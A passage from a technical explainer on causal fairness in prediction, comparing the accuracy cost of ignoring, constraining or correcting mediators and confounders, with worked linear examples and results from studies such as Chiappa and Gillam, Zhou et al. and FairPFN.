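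The accuracy cost is 0.29 when the other paths are free to change. The average prediction in each group stays the same, so the gap is still 2, but the direct effect grows from 1 to 2. The whole 0.29 is within-group cost. If the direct effect also has to stay at 1, as Plečko and Bareinboim's definition requires, the gap must narrow by 1. This adds a between-group cost of 0.25, for a total of 0.54. Setting both effects to zero on average has a cost of 1.29. If the predictor ignores W, the costs in these two cases are 1.25 and 2, so the average constraint lowers the cost by about 0.71 in each case, all of it within groups.

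The predictor that achieves this saving is a strange one. It leaves group 0's predictions at W, but for group 1 it predicts

1 + W + (e^(0.5 − W) − 1)/1.718

A member of group 1 gets a prediction of 1.77 at W = 1 and 1.38 at W = 0, but 2.03 at W = −1. People with very little experience get higher predictions than people with an ordinary amount, which cancels the advantage that experience still gives to others. When we make the comparison person by person, with X held at 1, the path through experience still raises the prediction for about 69% of people and lowers it for the rest, in some cases by a lot.

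Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, object to average constraints because they allow this kind of cancellation. To make the indirect effect zero for each person in the linear example, a predictor must predict the same value at W and W + 1, for every W. A prediction that rises steadily with experience can't do this, so in practice the predictor has to ignore W, at the full within-group cost of 1.

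According to a formula in *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (2019), the chi-square distance between two normal distributions is infinite if the first has at least twice the variance of the second. So if the variance of experience in group 0 were at least twice that in group 1, even an arbitrarily small loss of accuracy would be enough to meet the average constraint. The predictor would make enormous changes for a few people in group 1 with extreme experience and treat nearly everyone else as before.

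A mediator with a few categories, like the Berkeley departments, does not have such extremes. Removing the indirect effect on average has an accuracy cost of about 0.012, compared with 0.037 for ignoring the department and predicting from sex alone. But the men's predictions still change a lot. For men who applied to department E, which received a much larger share of the women's applications than of the men's, the predicted admission rate would rise from 28% to 55%. For men in department A, it would fall from 62% to 51%. The women's predictions and the overall gap would not change.

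### Small effects can be expensive

Now suppose that X raises W by only 0.1 instead of 1. The indirect effect contributes 0.1 to the gap, and the chi-square distance falls to e^0.01 − 1 ≈ 0.01005. Removing the effect exactly, on average, costs

0.1² × 0.5 / 0.01005 ≈ 0.50

This accuracy loss is larger than the 0.29 for an effect ten times as large. It is also about 200 times the loss from removing a direct effect of 0.1, which is at most 0.0025.

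This happens because the two groups now have almost the same distribution of experience. Almost any change to the predictions affects both averages in the comparison about equally, so it takes a very large change to move the difference between them. In the formula, Δ² is γ²β², and χ² is approximately β²/σ² when β is small, so β² cancels and the cost is about P(X = 1) · γ²σ². This is the within-group variance in predictions that W accounts for, counted only for group 1.

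The best constrained predictor therefore stops using experience for group 1, predicting about 1.1 for most of its members, but still uses experience in full for group 0. Ignoring W for both groups costs 1.0025, of which only 0.0025 is between-group cost. If β were exactly zero, there would be nothing to remove and no cost, so the cost of exact removal jumps from zero to about 0.5 as soon as X has any influence on W.

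Chikahara and colleagues describe a hiring decision in which the employer regards any effect of gender through an applicant's number of children as unfair. But gender may have only a slight influence on the number of children in the records, and that number may also reflect unrecorded traits that matter for the job, such as communication skills. Dropping the variable would then seriously reduce accuracy and barely improve fairness. In Plečko and Bareinboim's credit data, removing the indirect effect of gender narrowed the gap by only about 1.5 percentage points but reduced AUROC by about 5%.

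Chikahara and colleagues also compared dropping features with an average constraint on the Adult census data. They counted the direct effect of gender and its effects through marital status as unfair. A neural network predicted high incomes with 83.2% accuracy without a constraint, 81.2% with the average constraint, and 74.7% when they dropped the features on the unfair paths. About three quarters of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so dropping the features made the model no better than predicting a low income for everyone. On German credit records, the three accuracies were 81%, 78% and 73%. Both comparisons include the direct effect, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by removing the effects through mediators alone. But as in the linear example, the average constraint reduced accuracy much less than ignoring the variables did.

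### Tolerances

Exact removal is often unnecessary, and Nabi and Benkeser note that their approach also works if the effect only has to stay below a threshold. To remove a fraction k of an effect, the predictor has to change it by kΔ instead of Δ. The accuracy loss is proportional to the square of this change, so it is k² times the loss from removing the whole effect. Removing half of an effect loses a quarter as much accuracy as removing all of it, and removing 90% loses 81% as much, so the last tenth accounts for 19% of the full loss.

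This matters most when removing a small effect greatly reduces accuracy. With an indirect effect of 0.1, exact removal causes an accuracy loss of 0.50. A tolerance of 0.05 reduces this loss to about 0.12, and a tolerance of 0.1 makes it zero. The same rule applies if we shrink the weight of W instead of dropping it. In the original example, halving the weight of W and adjusting the intercept halves the indirect effect with an accuracy loss of 0.31, a quarter of the 1.25 lost by dropping W.

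Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, prove a similar result for a strict form of demographic parity, which requires every group to have the same distribution of predictions. They measure unfairness as the average squared distance between each group's distribution and a common distribution that lies between them. The best predictor that keeps a share α of the original unfairness loses (1 − √α)² as much accuracy as one that removes all of it. Halving the unfairness therefore causes only about 8.6% of the loss of accuracy that removing it entirely would cause.

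That is much less than the quarter above only because the units differ. Halving a squared distance reduces the distance itself by only 29%, and 0.29² is about 0.085. Comparing accuracy losses therefore requires knowing whether a tolerance refers to the gap or to its square. In Chzhen and Schreuder's result, the best partly fair predictor is a weighted average of the unconstrained predictor and the fully fair one, as in the k² rule for a single path.

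Some training methods set the tolerance indirectly. Plečko and Bareinboim add a penalty to the training loss, λ times the squared violation of each constraint. With a penalty on the indirect effect alone, the predictor that minimizes the loss removes a fraction λ/(λ + 1/E[G²]) of that effect. For λ = 1, this is 77% in the original example, but only 2% if X raises W by 0.1. A fixed penalty therefore removes very little of a small effect when removing it would greatly reduce accuracy relative to the effect's size.

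To avoid choosing λ by hand, they search for the smallest value at which statistical tests on held-out data no longer detect a violation. Violations are harder to detect in a small dataset, so a larger effect can remain. The measured loss of accuracy may then be smaller simply because the search stopped sooner.

### When a mediator is cheap to constrain

Ignoring a mediator reduces accuracy only slightly if the mediator adds little to what the other inputs predict. Suppose X raises W by 1, as in the original example, but each unit of W raises Y by only 0.1. The indirect gap is 0.1, the same as in the case where W predicts strongly and X barely influences it. But the accuracy loss from ignoring W is now 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125, about 80 times smaller than the 1.0025 in that case.

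The within-group part is also small if the mediator mostly encodes the attribute. Suppose γ and β are both back at 1 and the noise in W has a variance of 0.01, so that people in the same group have almost the same experience. Ignoring W while keeping the weight of X then raises the error by 0.26, barely more than the 0.25 from removing the direct effect. If we refit the weight of X after dropping W, the increase falls to 0.01, but only because the new weight includes almost everything that W contributed, and the gap stays at 2.

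Constraining only the average indirect effect also reduces accuracy only slightly in this situation. With a noise variance of 0.25, the chi-square distance is e⁴ − 1 ≈ 53.6 and the accuracy loss is about 0.009. The predictor changes mostly for the few members of group 1 whose experience is typical of group 0. An analyst would need many records of such people to estimate the effect reliably, but the data contain very few of them when the mediator nearly reveals the attribute.

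## Correcting a mediator instead of ignoring it

A predictor that ignores a mediator loses individual differences along with the protected attribute's influence. To keep those differences, Chiappa and Gillam proposed estimating how much of a person's mediator value comes from the attribute, removing that part, and predicting from the rest. In the linear example, where W = X + noise, this means using W − X instead of W.

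### The correction step by step

Chiappa and Gillam explain the method with their linear model of two mediators, in which the attribute's own influence on L is acceptable but its direct effect and its influence through M are unfair. Here is a version with invented numbers and no confounders:

M = 2X + individual deviation

L = X + 0.5M + individual deviation

Y = X + M + L + noise

Take a person with X = 1, M = 5 and L = 6, and let X = 0 be the baseline.

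1. Estimate the deviations. The first equation predicts an M of 2, so this person's deviation is 3. The second predicts an L of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, which leaves a deviation of 2.5.
2. Recompute M with X at the baseline: 0 + 3 = 3.
3. Recompute L. X stays at 1 here because this link is acceptable, but M takes its corrected value: 1 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 5.
4. Predict Y with X at the baseline on the direct link: 0 + 3 + 5 = 8.

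The unconstrained prediction is 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. The difference of 4 is the unfair effect, made up of 1 from the direct link, 2 from M, and 1 from M's influence on L. In a linear model the difference is the same for every member of group 1, so the correction doesn't change how people rank within a group.

Real relationships are rarely linear, and mediators such as marital status are categories. For these cases, Chiappa and Gillam place a hidden variable behind each mediator to represent what is specific to the person. A neural network estimates the hidden variable's likely values from the person's record. The method then draws several hundred of these values, recomputes the mediator from each one with the attribute set to its baseline value, and averages the resulting predictions.

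If the assumed equations are wrong, the deviations may still contain information about the attribute X. For example, if X affects the spread of the mediator W as well as its average, subtracting the average difference leaves larger deviations in one group than in the other. Chiappa and Gillam therefore add a training penalty that pushes the hidden variables towards the same distribution in both groups.

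### Averaging over the mediators

Nabi and Shpitser deliberately discard the individual information. Their method looks for the distribution closest to the real one in which the unfair effect is zero or small, which they call a "fair world". New applicants come from the real world, and Nabi and Shpitser see no unique way to determine what mediator value each would have had in the fair one, so their model averages over all possible values. They accept the loss of accuracy as unavoidable because, in their view, making the best possible use of the information is discriminatory.

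In the linear example, removing both effects this way gives everyone a prediction of 1, with an excess loss of 2, the same as ignoring W. Averaging over W can add a lot of loss even if only the direct effect is unfair. One version of the method constrains the equations for both W and Y, so it has to average over W. Its prediction would be 1.2X + 0.4, with an excess loss of 1.16, while dropping X and refitting the weight of W would give an excess loss of only 0.20.

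*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019), a later paper by the same group, calls the averaging inefficient and avoids it when the new people's records are available as a batch. It treats their outcomes as missing values and fits one constrained model to the old and new records together. In a simulation with 5,000 records, a fifth of them without outcomes, the unconstrained model had a direct effect of 2.19 and a mean squared error of 1.00. The older method removed the effect but raised the error to 3.50, while the best of the new methods raised it only to 1.17.

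Some of that improvement may arise because the new method can also reweight people's background characteristics, so the direct effect is close to zero in the reweighted population but not necessarily in the real one. Nabi and colleagues object that Chiappa and Gillam's assumptions about hidden variables are often hard to verify, while their own method needs only the causal diagram to identify the effect.

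### The cost in the linear example

To remove only the indirect effect, we keep X and replace W with W − X. The prediction becomes X + (W − X), which is W. This is too low by 0.5 on average, so we add 0.5 and get W + 0.5, with an excess loss of 0.25. To remove both effects, we also take out the direct contribution of X. After we correct the average again, the prediction is W − X + 1, with an excess loss of 1.

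| Effects removed | Ignoring W | Effects zero only on average | Correcting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Direct and indirect | 2 | 1.29 | 1 |

Removing the direct effect alone also adds 0.25 to the error, so removing either effect, which contribute equally to the gap, now adds the same error. If X raises W by β and each unit of W raises Y by γ, ignoring W adds γ²β²/4 + γ²σ², while correcting it adds only γ²β²/4. The difference, γ²σ², comes entirely from discarding W's within-group variation. It does not depend on β, so correcting W instead of ignoring it avoids a larger share of the added error when β is small. With β = 0.1 and γ = σ = 1, ignoring W adds 1.0025 and correcting it adds 0.0025.

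The added constants matter. If we take group 0 as the baseline and add nothing, the loss is 0.5 when we remove the indirect effect and 2 when we remove both effects, and the second loss is no better than ignoring W. Adding the same constant for everyone doesn't affect the comparison between groups, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### The best counterfactually fair prediction

Removing both effects by correction produces a counterfactually fair predictor. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues built such predictors in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) but did not show how accurate the best one could be. Zhou, Liu and colleagues later showed this in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024).

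Let m be the unconstrained predictor, and consider a person with attribute x and mediator w. Let x′ be the other value of the attribute, and w′ the mediator value that this person would have had under x′. The best counterfactually fair prediction is

f = P(X = x) · m(x, w) + P(X = x′) · m(x′, w′)

We run the unconstrained predictor on the person's actual record and on their counterfactual record, then average the two results, weighted by the groups' shares of the population.

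A fair predictor has to treat both versions of a person alike, so it can depend only on U, the part of the person that the attribute does not influence. Under squared error, the best prediction from U is the average outcome among people with that U. If U is independent of X, those people belong to the two groups in the same proportions as the whole population, and these proportions are the weights in the formula.

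Write m₁(U) and m₀(U) for the unconstrained predictions that a person with a given U would receive in group 1 and group 0, and p for the share of group 1. The excess loss is then

squared error: p(1 − p) · E[(m₁(U) − m₀(U))²]

cross-entropy: I(X; Y | U)

Cross-entropy is another name for log loss. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | U) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y if we already know U.

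In the linear example, U is the noise in W. The two predictions are 2 + U and U, and their average is U + 1, which equals W − X + 1. The excess loss is 0.25 × 2² = 1, as before. For a yes-or-no outcome, suppose the groups are equally large and a borrower with a given U would repay with probability 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 0. The fair prediction is 50%. Using it raises the squared error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01 and the cross-entropy by about 0.02, from 0.673 to 0.693.

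The formula squares the difference for each U before averaging. If an attribute raises half of the predictions and lowers the other half by the same amount, its average effect is zero, but making the predictions counterfactually fair still reduces accuracy. The theorem also covers only removing the attribute's entire influence, so it does not give the best predictor when some paths are acceptable.

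### Recovering the individual deviation

Zhou and colleagues assume that U is independent of the attribute and that the relationship between U and the observed features is invertible within each group, meaning that a person's group and features determine their U exactly. In the linear example, U is W − X. Invertibility fails for the Berkeley departments, because applicants with many different inclinations choose the same department. We cannot tell from a woman's application to department C which department she would have chosen as a man, only that some choices are more likely than others. Zhou and colleagues expect that it is enough for the features to carry a lot of information about U, and they relaxed the invertibility assumption in one experiment.

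Even when the relationship is invertible, we cannot tell from the data which relationship is right. Suppose the noise U in W is normal, and W = U in group 0 but W = 1 − U in group 1. The records would have the same distribution as before, because the noise is symmetric. But someone with high experience in group 0 would now have had low experience in group 1. Each person's two predictions are U and 2 − U, which always average to 1, and the excess loss is 2 instead of 1. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions generally cannot be refuted, even with experiments on every variable.

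Chikahara and colleagues object that Chiappa and Gillam's method guarantees fairness to individuals only if each deviation is added to the rest of its equation. In their example, a random factor multiplies a person's qualifications instead.

Zhou and colleagues show that if the counterfactuals are off by at most ε, and the predictor changes by at most K for each unit of change in its inputs, the remaining effect of the attribute is at most Kε. In the linear example, K is 1, so errors of up to 0.1 leave an effect of at most 0.1. By their bound for squared error, the excess loss rises from 1 to at most about 1.10.

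### What it means to remove an effect

The corrected predictor W − X + 1 differs from the first section's W − X only by a constant, so it has the same natural direct effect of −1 and the same effect of +1 through W. These effects cancel, but under the natural-effect definitions the correction has removed neither of them.

We obtained W + 0.5 by correcting W to remove the indirect effect, but it is also the predictor that removes the direct effect while keeping the weight of W at 1. Its natural direct effect is 0 and its effect through W is still 1. The formulas match exactly only because the direct and indirect contributions are equal in this example. In any linear model with one mediator, though, the correction changes the weight of X and not the weight of W.

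The disagreement is about which inputs to consider. Chiappa and Gillam's method in effect predicts from X and the individual deviation U. Written in terms of X and U, W + 0.5 is X + U + 0.5, where X acts only through the acceptable direct link, and W − X + 1 is U + 1, which X does not influence.

Kusner and colleagues note in their supplement that a counterfactually fair prediction will usually differ between groups among people with the same observed features, so the attribute looks like a cause of the prediction. They do not consider this a contradiction, because the comparison involves different people. Suppose two people both have W = 1, one in group 0 and one in group 1. The first has a deviation of 1 and the second a deviation of 0, so W − X + 1 gives them 2 and 1. Someone who thinks in terms of natural effects would see the lower prediction as a penalty for belonging to group 1, while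 Kusner and colleagues attribute it to a difference in the part of each person's record that the attribute did not produce.

The measured loss depends on the choice of definition. In the linear example, correcting the mediator gives an excess loss of 1, compared with 1.29 for the best predictor whose natural direct and indirect effects are both zero on average. The corrected predictor can have a lower loss because it does not satisfy those constraints. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) adds a definition that does not rely on intervening on the attribute. Its experiments on law-school data suggest that this choice can also affect which models count as fair.

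### Using the attribute at prediction time

Correcting a mediator usually requires using each person's X at prediction time, which may be illegal. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employment decisions that discriminate on protected characteristics, and courts treat decisions based explicitly on such a characteristic as disparate treatment. In a 1996 ruling cited by Nabi and Shpitser, a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. If "everything else" includes experience, W − X + 1 fails this test.

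But banning X as an input would raise the excess loss in the linear example from 1 to 2, because a counterfactually fair predictor without X can't in practice use W either.

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) defends using the attribute in a related setting. It considers methods that try to equalise the rate of positive decisions between groups, using the attribute in training but not at prediction time. If the other features reveal the attribute completely, such a method can reconstruct it and treat the groups differently anyway. If they reveal it only partly, the method has to favour people who resemble the disadvantaged group.

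The main illustration is a simulated employer that has hired purely on experience, which men have more of on average. A method without access to gender nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by using hair length, which was irrelevant to the job. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men who would otherwise have been rejected.

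They also prove that for any pair of hiring rates, the most accurate rule uses the attribute and sets a separate threshold for each group. To test this, they took records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science and relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Without a constraint, the predicted admission rate for women was 71.4% of the rate for men. The method that had no access to gender raised this to 77.6%, and separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy. Separate thresholds could bring the ratio to about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

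These results concern equal decision rates, not causal paths, so they support mediator correction only by analogy. Kusner and colleagues give a more relevant example, in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while people of a certain race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. In a linear model, an insurer that uses both race and car colour can separate the two reasons for owning a red car. If it leaves race out, it overcharges careful drivers of that race.

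Lipton and colleagues themselves note that the legal status of treating groups differently is debated, and that it may itself be discrimination in some settings. They add that methods that don't use the attribute at prediction time resemble designing a fair test in advance, which fits well with the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. By contrast, *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that such methods may worsen the injustices they are meant to address once people respond to the incentives the methods create.

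Correcting the mediator also requires the institution to collect the attribute from everyone, and some people will refuse to give it or will have it recorded wrongly. In the linear example, a wrong X moves the prediction W − X + 1 by one unit, as much as a standard deviation of the noise in Y.

### Early experiments, 2017 to 2024

The experiments before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but they remain useful for comparing methods on the same data.

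Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They assumed that race and sex influence entrance test scores and earlier grades. To correct these mediators, they predicted each from race and sex and used only the residuals as inputs. In another version, they inferred each student's knowledge as a hidden variable, which requires weaker assumptions.

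| Predictor | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| Race and sex dropped | 0.894 |
| Residuals only | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge only | 0.929 |

Using only the residuals raises the squared error from 0.762 to 0.843, or about 11%. Kusner and colleagues did not test a predictor that ignores grades and test scores, so the figures do not show how much more accurate it is to correct these variables than to ignore them.

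Results on the Adult census data can be compared more closely because three teams tried to remove the same effects of sex, namely the direct effect and the effects through marital status.

| Method | Accuracy without constraint | Accuracy with unfair effects removed |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over mediators (Nabi and Shpitser) | 82% | 72% |
| Correction, 8,000 training steps (Chiappa and Gillam) | 82.9% | 80.2% |
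| Correction, 15,000 steps | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| Correction, 20,000 steps | 80.6% | 74.0% |
| Correction, repeated by Chikahara and colleagues | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| Chikahara and colleagues' own method | 83.2% | 75.2% |

Averaging did worse than predicting a low income for everyone, which is right about three times in four. Correction lost only about three points of accuracy at first, but the loss depended on when training stopped. After 5,000 steps, before the penalty on group differences began, the hidden variable for marital status still differed strongly between men and women. The penalty had removed most of this difference by 8,000 steps, and further training mostly reduced accuracy. By 20,000 steps the corrected predictor was no better than a dummy classifier. When Chikahara and colleagues repeated the method, it was less accurate than dropping the affected features, which gave 74.7%. They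 compared it with an unconstrained model of a different type, so the model type may explain part of the loss.

Chikahara and colleagues' method limits the probability that switching the attribute along the unfair paths changes a person's decision. Nobody can observe this probability, so the method penalises an upper bound on it. The bound reaches zero only if everyone receives the same decision, which probably explains why the method's accuracy was so close to that of a constant prediction.

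Correction seemed to have almost no effect on accuracy when Chiappa and Gillam tested it on the German Credit data. They removed the direct effect of sex on credit risk and its effect through savings, housing and checking account status. At the end of training, accuracy was 76.0% with and without the correction. The test set had only 300 people, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Chikahara and colleagues also measured 76.0% with the correction, but their unconstrained model reached 81.0%. Their own method reached 75.0%.

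Zhou and colleagues tested their averaging formula on simulated data with known counterfactuals. It had the lowest error of the counterfactually fair methods, including one that predicts from U alone. In theory, a perfectly fitted predictor based on U is the same as theirs, so this advantage must come from easier estimation. They then trained a generator on the law-school data to produce known counterfactuals, which they hid from the methods. To cope with errors in the estimated counterfactuals, they also trained the predictor on each person's counterfactual record, paired with the actual outcome. This version had lower error and a smaller remaining effect of gender than the earlier methods, but higher error than the unconstrained predictor.

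### FairPFN

All of these corrections need a causal diagram or an estimate of each person's counterfactual record. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, trained a model that needs neither. They generated about 1.5 million random causal models, drew a dataset from each, and recomputed the outcomes after cutting every causal link leading out of the protected attribute. They then trained a transformer, a type of neural network, to predict these fair outcomes from the original, biased data. To apply it to a new dataset, the user only has to indicate which column contains the protected attribute.

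FairPFN was tested on 600 simulated datasets with between 100 and 10,000 records. In 40% of them, no other tested method was both more accurate and better at removing the attribute's average effect. The remaining effect was usually within 0.2 of zero on a probability scale, and the largest errors came mostly from datasets with fewer than 250 records.

On the law-school and Adult data, the average remaining effect was below 0.01 and accuracy was close to that of the unconstrained model. For individuals, switching the attribute changed the predicted probability by less than 0.05 in the law-school data but by up to 0.2 in the Adult data. These figures depend on the causal diagrams that Robertson and colleagues assumed for the evaluation.

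One of their comparison methods takes a simple average of the factual and counterfactual predictions, which is Zhou and colleagues' formula when the groups are equally large. This method was more accurate than Kusner and colleagues' approach on the simulated data. FairPFN's predictions were close to this method's, with an average difference of 0.02 on the real data, although FairPFN is not given the counterfactual records.

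FairPFN removes all of the protected attribute's influence and cannot yet preserve effects that pass through an acceptable path. It handles only one binary attribute at a time. In the law-school data, removing the effect of race made the predictions more strongly correlated with sex. FairPFN also assumes that nothing else in the data influences the attribute or shares a cause with it. When Robertson and colleagues violated this assumption, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier.

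## Removing spurious effects that come from background factors

Two groups can have different average outcomes even if the protected attribute influences nothing. In the first section's pay example, men earned £1,000 more only because they were two years older on average and pay rose by £500 per year of age. An accurate predictor reproduces this gap even without data on sex, because it can predict pay from age.

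In *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025) found a large real-world example of spurious effects in intensive care. They compared death rates between non-Indigenous and Indigenous patients in 1,035,890 Australian records, and between white and African-American patients in 38,844 records from a Boston hospital. They treated age and sex as confounders in both datasets, and also socioeconomic status in the Australian one.

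| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| How much younger minority patients were | 13.6 years | 6.3 years |
| Death rate, majority minus minority | −0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Spurious part | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect part | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct part | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Being younger protects the minority patients and offsets much of the harm from their worse chronic health and more urgent admissions. Removing only the spurious effect from a predictor that reproduced these gaps would widen the Australian gap from 0.4 to 2.2 points and reverse the American one, from 0.8 to −0.3. So removing a spurious effect doesn't always bring the groups closer together.

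### One condition for each group

For a predictor f without mediators, the spurious effect for group x, as defined in the first section, is

NSE(x) = Σ f(x, z) · [P(z | x) − P(z)], summed over the values of z

The formula for each group contains only the predictions that f makes when X equals that group's value (1 or 0). Setting one effect to zero therefore does not constrain the other, and Plečko and Bareinboim require both to be zero.

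Constraining only the difference between the spurious effects for men and women would be too weak. Suppose a predictor adds £500 per year of age for men and subtracts £500 per year for women. If the average age is 42 for men, 40 for women and 41 overall, the spurious effect is +£500 for each group. These effects cancel in the difference between the groups' average predictions, but age still affects everyone's prediction.

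The second condition is redundant if the predictor uses Z in the same way for both groups. Let D be the difference between the groups' average contributions from Z, and let p be group 1's share of the population. The spurious effects are then (1 − p)D in group 1 and −pD in group 0, so if one is zero, the other is too. Their sizes can still differ greatly. When group 1 is 5% of the population, its effect is 19 times as large as group 0's.

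### The same records with a different arrow

We can modify the linear example by replacing the arrow from X to W with a correlation, so that changing a person's X no longer changes this variable. We now call the variable Z and can think of it as age in suitable units. It still averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, with a variance of 1 within each group, and Y = X + Z + noise.

The records have the same distribution as before. The gap is still 2 and the direct effect still contributes 1, but the other 1 is now spurious. It consists of +0.5 for group 1 and −0.5 for group 0. Ignoring Z while keeping the weight of X at 1 gives the predictor X + 0.5, as it did for the mediator, and the excess loss is again 1.25.

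| Requirement | Excess loss if the variable is a mediator | Excess loss if it is a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the variable, keep the weight of X | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Effect zero on average, checked in one group | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Effect zero on average, checked in both groups | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 1 | 0.20 |

The second and third rows assume normal noise and a direct effect that stays at 1. Each group's condition adds 0.29 to the loss within that group, and narrowing the gap by 1 adds 0.25. Plečko and Bareinboim's definition applies a condition in one group for the indirect effect and in both groups for the spurious effect, so relabelling the variable as a confounder would raise the loss from 0.54 to 0.83 without any change in the data. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) instead defines the spurious effect by setting everyone's attribute to x₁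 and comparing the two groups. This gives a single condition with the same formula as the one for the indirect effect, so the increase disappears.

Counterfactual fairness reduces accuracy five times as much for the mediator W as for the confounder Z because X influences W but not Z. A fair predictor may therefore use only the individual deviation, W − X, from the mediator. Each person would have had the same Z in the other group, so any function of Z is fair by this standard, including 1.2Z + 0.4, the predictor we get by dropping X and refitting.

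An analyst can't tell from an accuracy loss whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator, and has to decide that first, from knowledge of how the variable arose. Statisticians have long known this about regression. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) describes mediation and confounding as statistically identical and separable only on conceptual grounds. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) proves a related result for fairness tests by constructing two causal models with the same joint distribution of attribute, features, outcome and best prediction. Only one of the models contains discrimination as the paper defines it.

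### What determines the cost

As with a mediator, the cost of ignoring Z while keeping the weight of X has a within-group and a between-group part. If each unit of Z raises Y by γ, the groups' averages differ by δ, and Z has a variance of σ² within each group, this cost is

γ²σ² + p(1 − p)γ²δ²

The accuracy lost by removing spurious effects depends on how well the background factor predicts the outcome within groups and, usually much less, on how unevenly the factor is spread between groups.

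In the pay example, suppose that ages have a standard deviation of 12 years within each sex. Ignoring age then raises the mean squared error by 36.25 million (in squared pounds), of which only 0.25 million comes from the £1,000 gap. We could instead close the gap by lowering every man's prediction by £500 and raising every woman's by £500, which would raise the error by only 0.25 million. But predictions for men would then be £1,000 lower than for women of the same age, a direct effect that the original predictor didn't have.

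Even a large difference between groups in a background factor may add little to its variance if one group is small. Indigenous patients were 3.7% of the Australian records, so the 13.6-year age difference adds only 6.6 to the variance of age. If the standard deviation within the groups were 15 years, which is a guess, variation within the groups would add 225.

An average constraint preserves little more accuracy than ignoring the background factor Z when Z is spread almost evenly. In the linear example with δ = 0.1, setting both groups' spurious effects exactly to zero gives an accuracy loss of about 1.00, almost the same as ignoring Z. The loss for a mediator was 0.50, because that constraint affected only one group's predictions.

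### Splitting the effect among confounders

A designer may object to one background factor and accept another, which requires separate figures for each. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, show how to obtain them. With two confounders, where Z₁ may influence Z₂, the method computes three averages for group x:

1. The group's actual average outcome.
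2. The average if Z₁ had the same distribution as in the whole population, while Z₂ kept the distribution it has in group x for each value of Z₁.
3. The average if both had their population distributions.

The drop from the first average to the second is the contribution of Z₁, and the drop from the second to the third is the contribution of Z₂. The confounders have to be taken in causal order, since otherwise the data don't determine their contributions.

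The order of the factors also affects how much of the spurious effect is attributed to each. In an example from the paper's appendix, two yes-or-no factors each add 1 to the outcome, and each is present in 62% of group 1 but 50% of the population. The spurious effect for group 1 is 0.24. The stepwise calculation attributes about 0.14 of this to the first factor and 0.10 to the second, because the first also makes the second more likely.

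The method was also applied to the COMPAS records, with sex and age as confounders of race. The spurious effect for white defendants was −2.6 percentage points, meaning that they reoffended at a rate 2.6 points lower than all defendants would if everyone's race were set to white. Sex accounted for −0.4 points and age for −2.2, about 85% of the total. These are shares of the effect, not of the accuracy loss, which also depends on how well age predicts reoffending among defendants of the same race.

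### Age, nationality and postcode

Age is the clearest confounder of the three, because sex and race don't affect it. Some epidemiologists would still not call it a confounder, since age doesn't cause race either. *The Impact of Neighborhood-level Racial and Economic Segregation on Low-Risk Cesarean Delivery* says that age is not a confounder by definition, but adjusts for it because it differs between racial groups. The standard fairness model requires only that a confounder be correlated with the protected attribute.

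The attribute can nevertheless influence who appears in the records. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, and Plečko and colleagues suspect this is due to worse access to primary care. If the additional patients are disproportionately young, ethnicity causes part of the age difference between Indigenous and other patients by affecting who is admitted, although it does not affect any patient's age.

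In the salary example, nationality and race are confounders because sex does not determine either one. Deciding to leave the spurious effect of sex in place does not settle whether an employer may base pay on nationality or race. That question requires a separate analysis for each, with it as the protected attribute.

Postcode is the most disputed background factor. Plečko and Bareinboim list it as a confounder, and Plečko still does in 2026. The 2023 paper also mentions redlining, in which lenders reject applicants because of where they live and so disproportionately reject members of some minorities. Where people live may result from discrimination. If a landlord turned a woman away because of her race, her present postcode is a mediator. If a bank refused her grandparents a mortgage, her own race did not determine the neighbourhood she was born into, although the same history connects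 the two.

Health researchers have disagreed about whether socioeconomic position is a confounder or a mediator of the effect of race. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* suggests that this may depend on when position is measured. Position at birth may be a confounder because of earlier social and historical processes, while position in adulthood may carry part of the effect of race. The paper also cites Kaufman and Cooper's view that in a racially stratified society a person's race comes before all of their measured social circumstances. The Australian study used socioeconomic status as a confounder, while the study of caesarean deliveries classed education, insurance and rural residence as mediators, on the grounds that no measured variable causes race.

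*On the causal interpretation of race in regressions* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) offers a way to interpret such figures without treating race as a cause. Under some conditions, the racial difference that remains after adjusting for early-life socioeconomic status can show how much inequality would persist if the groups had started life with the same socioeconomic distribution. An analyst could also ask how much would persist if the groups had the same distribution of childhood postcodes, without deciding the direction of causation.

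### Whether to remove spurious effects

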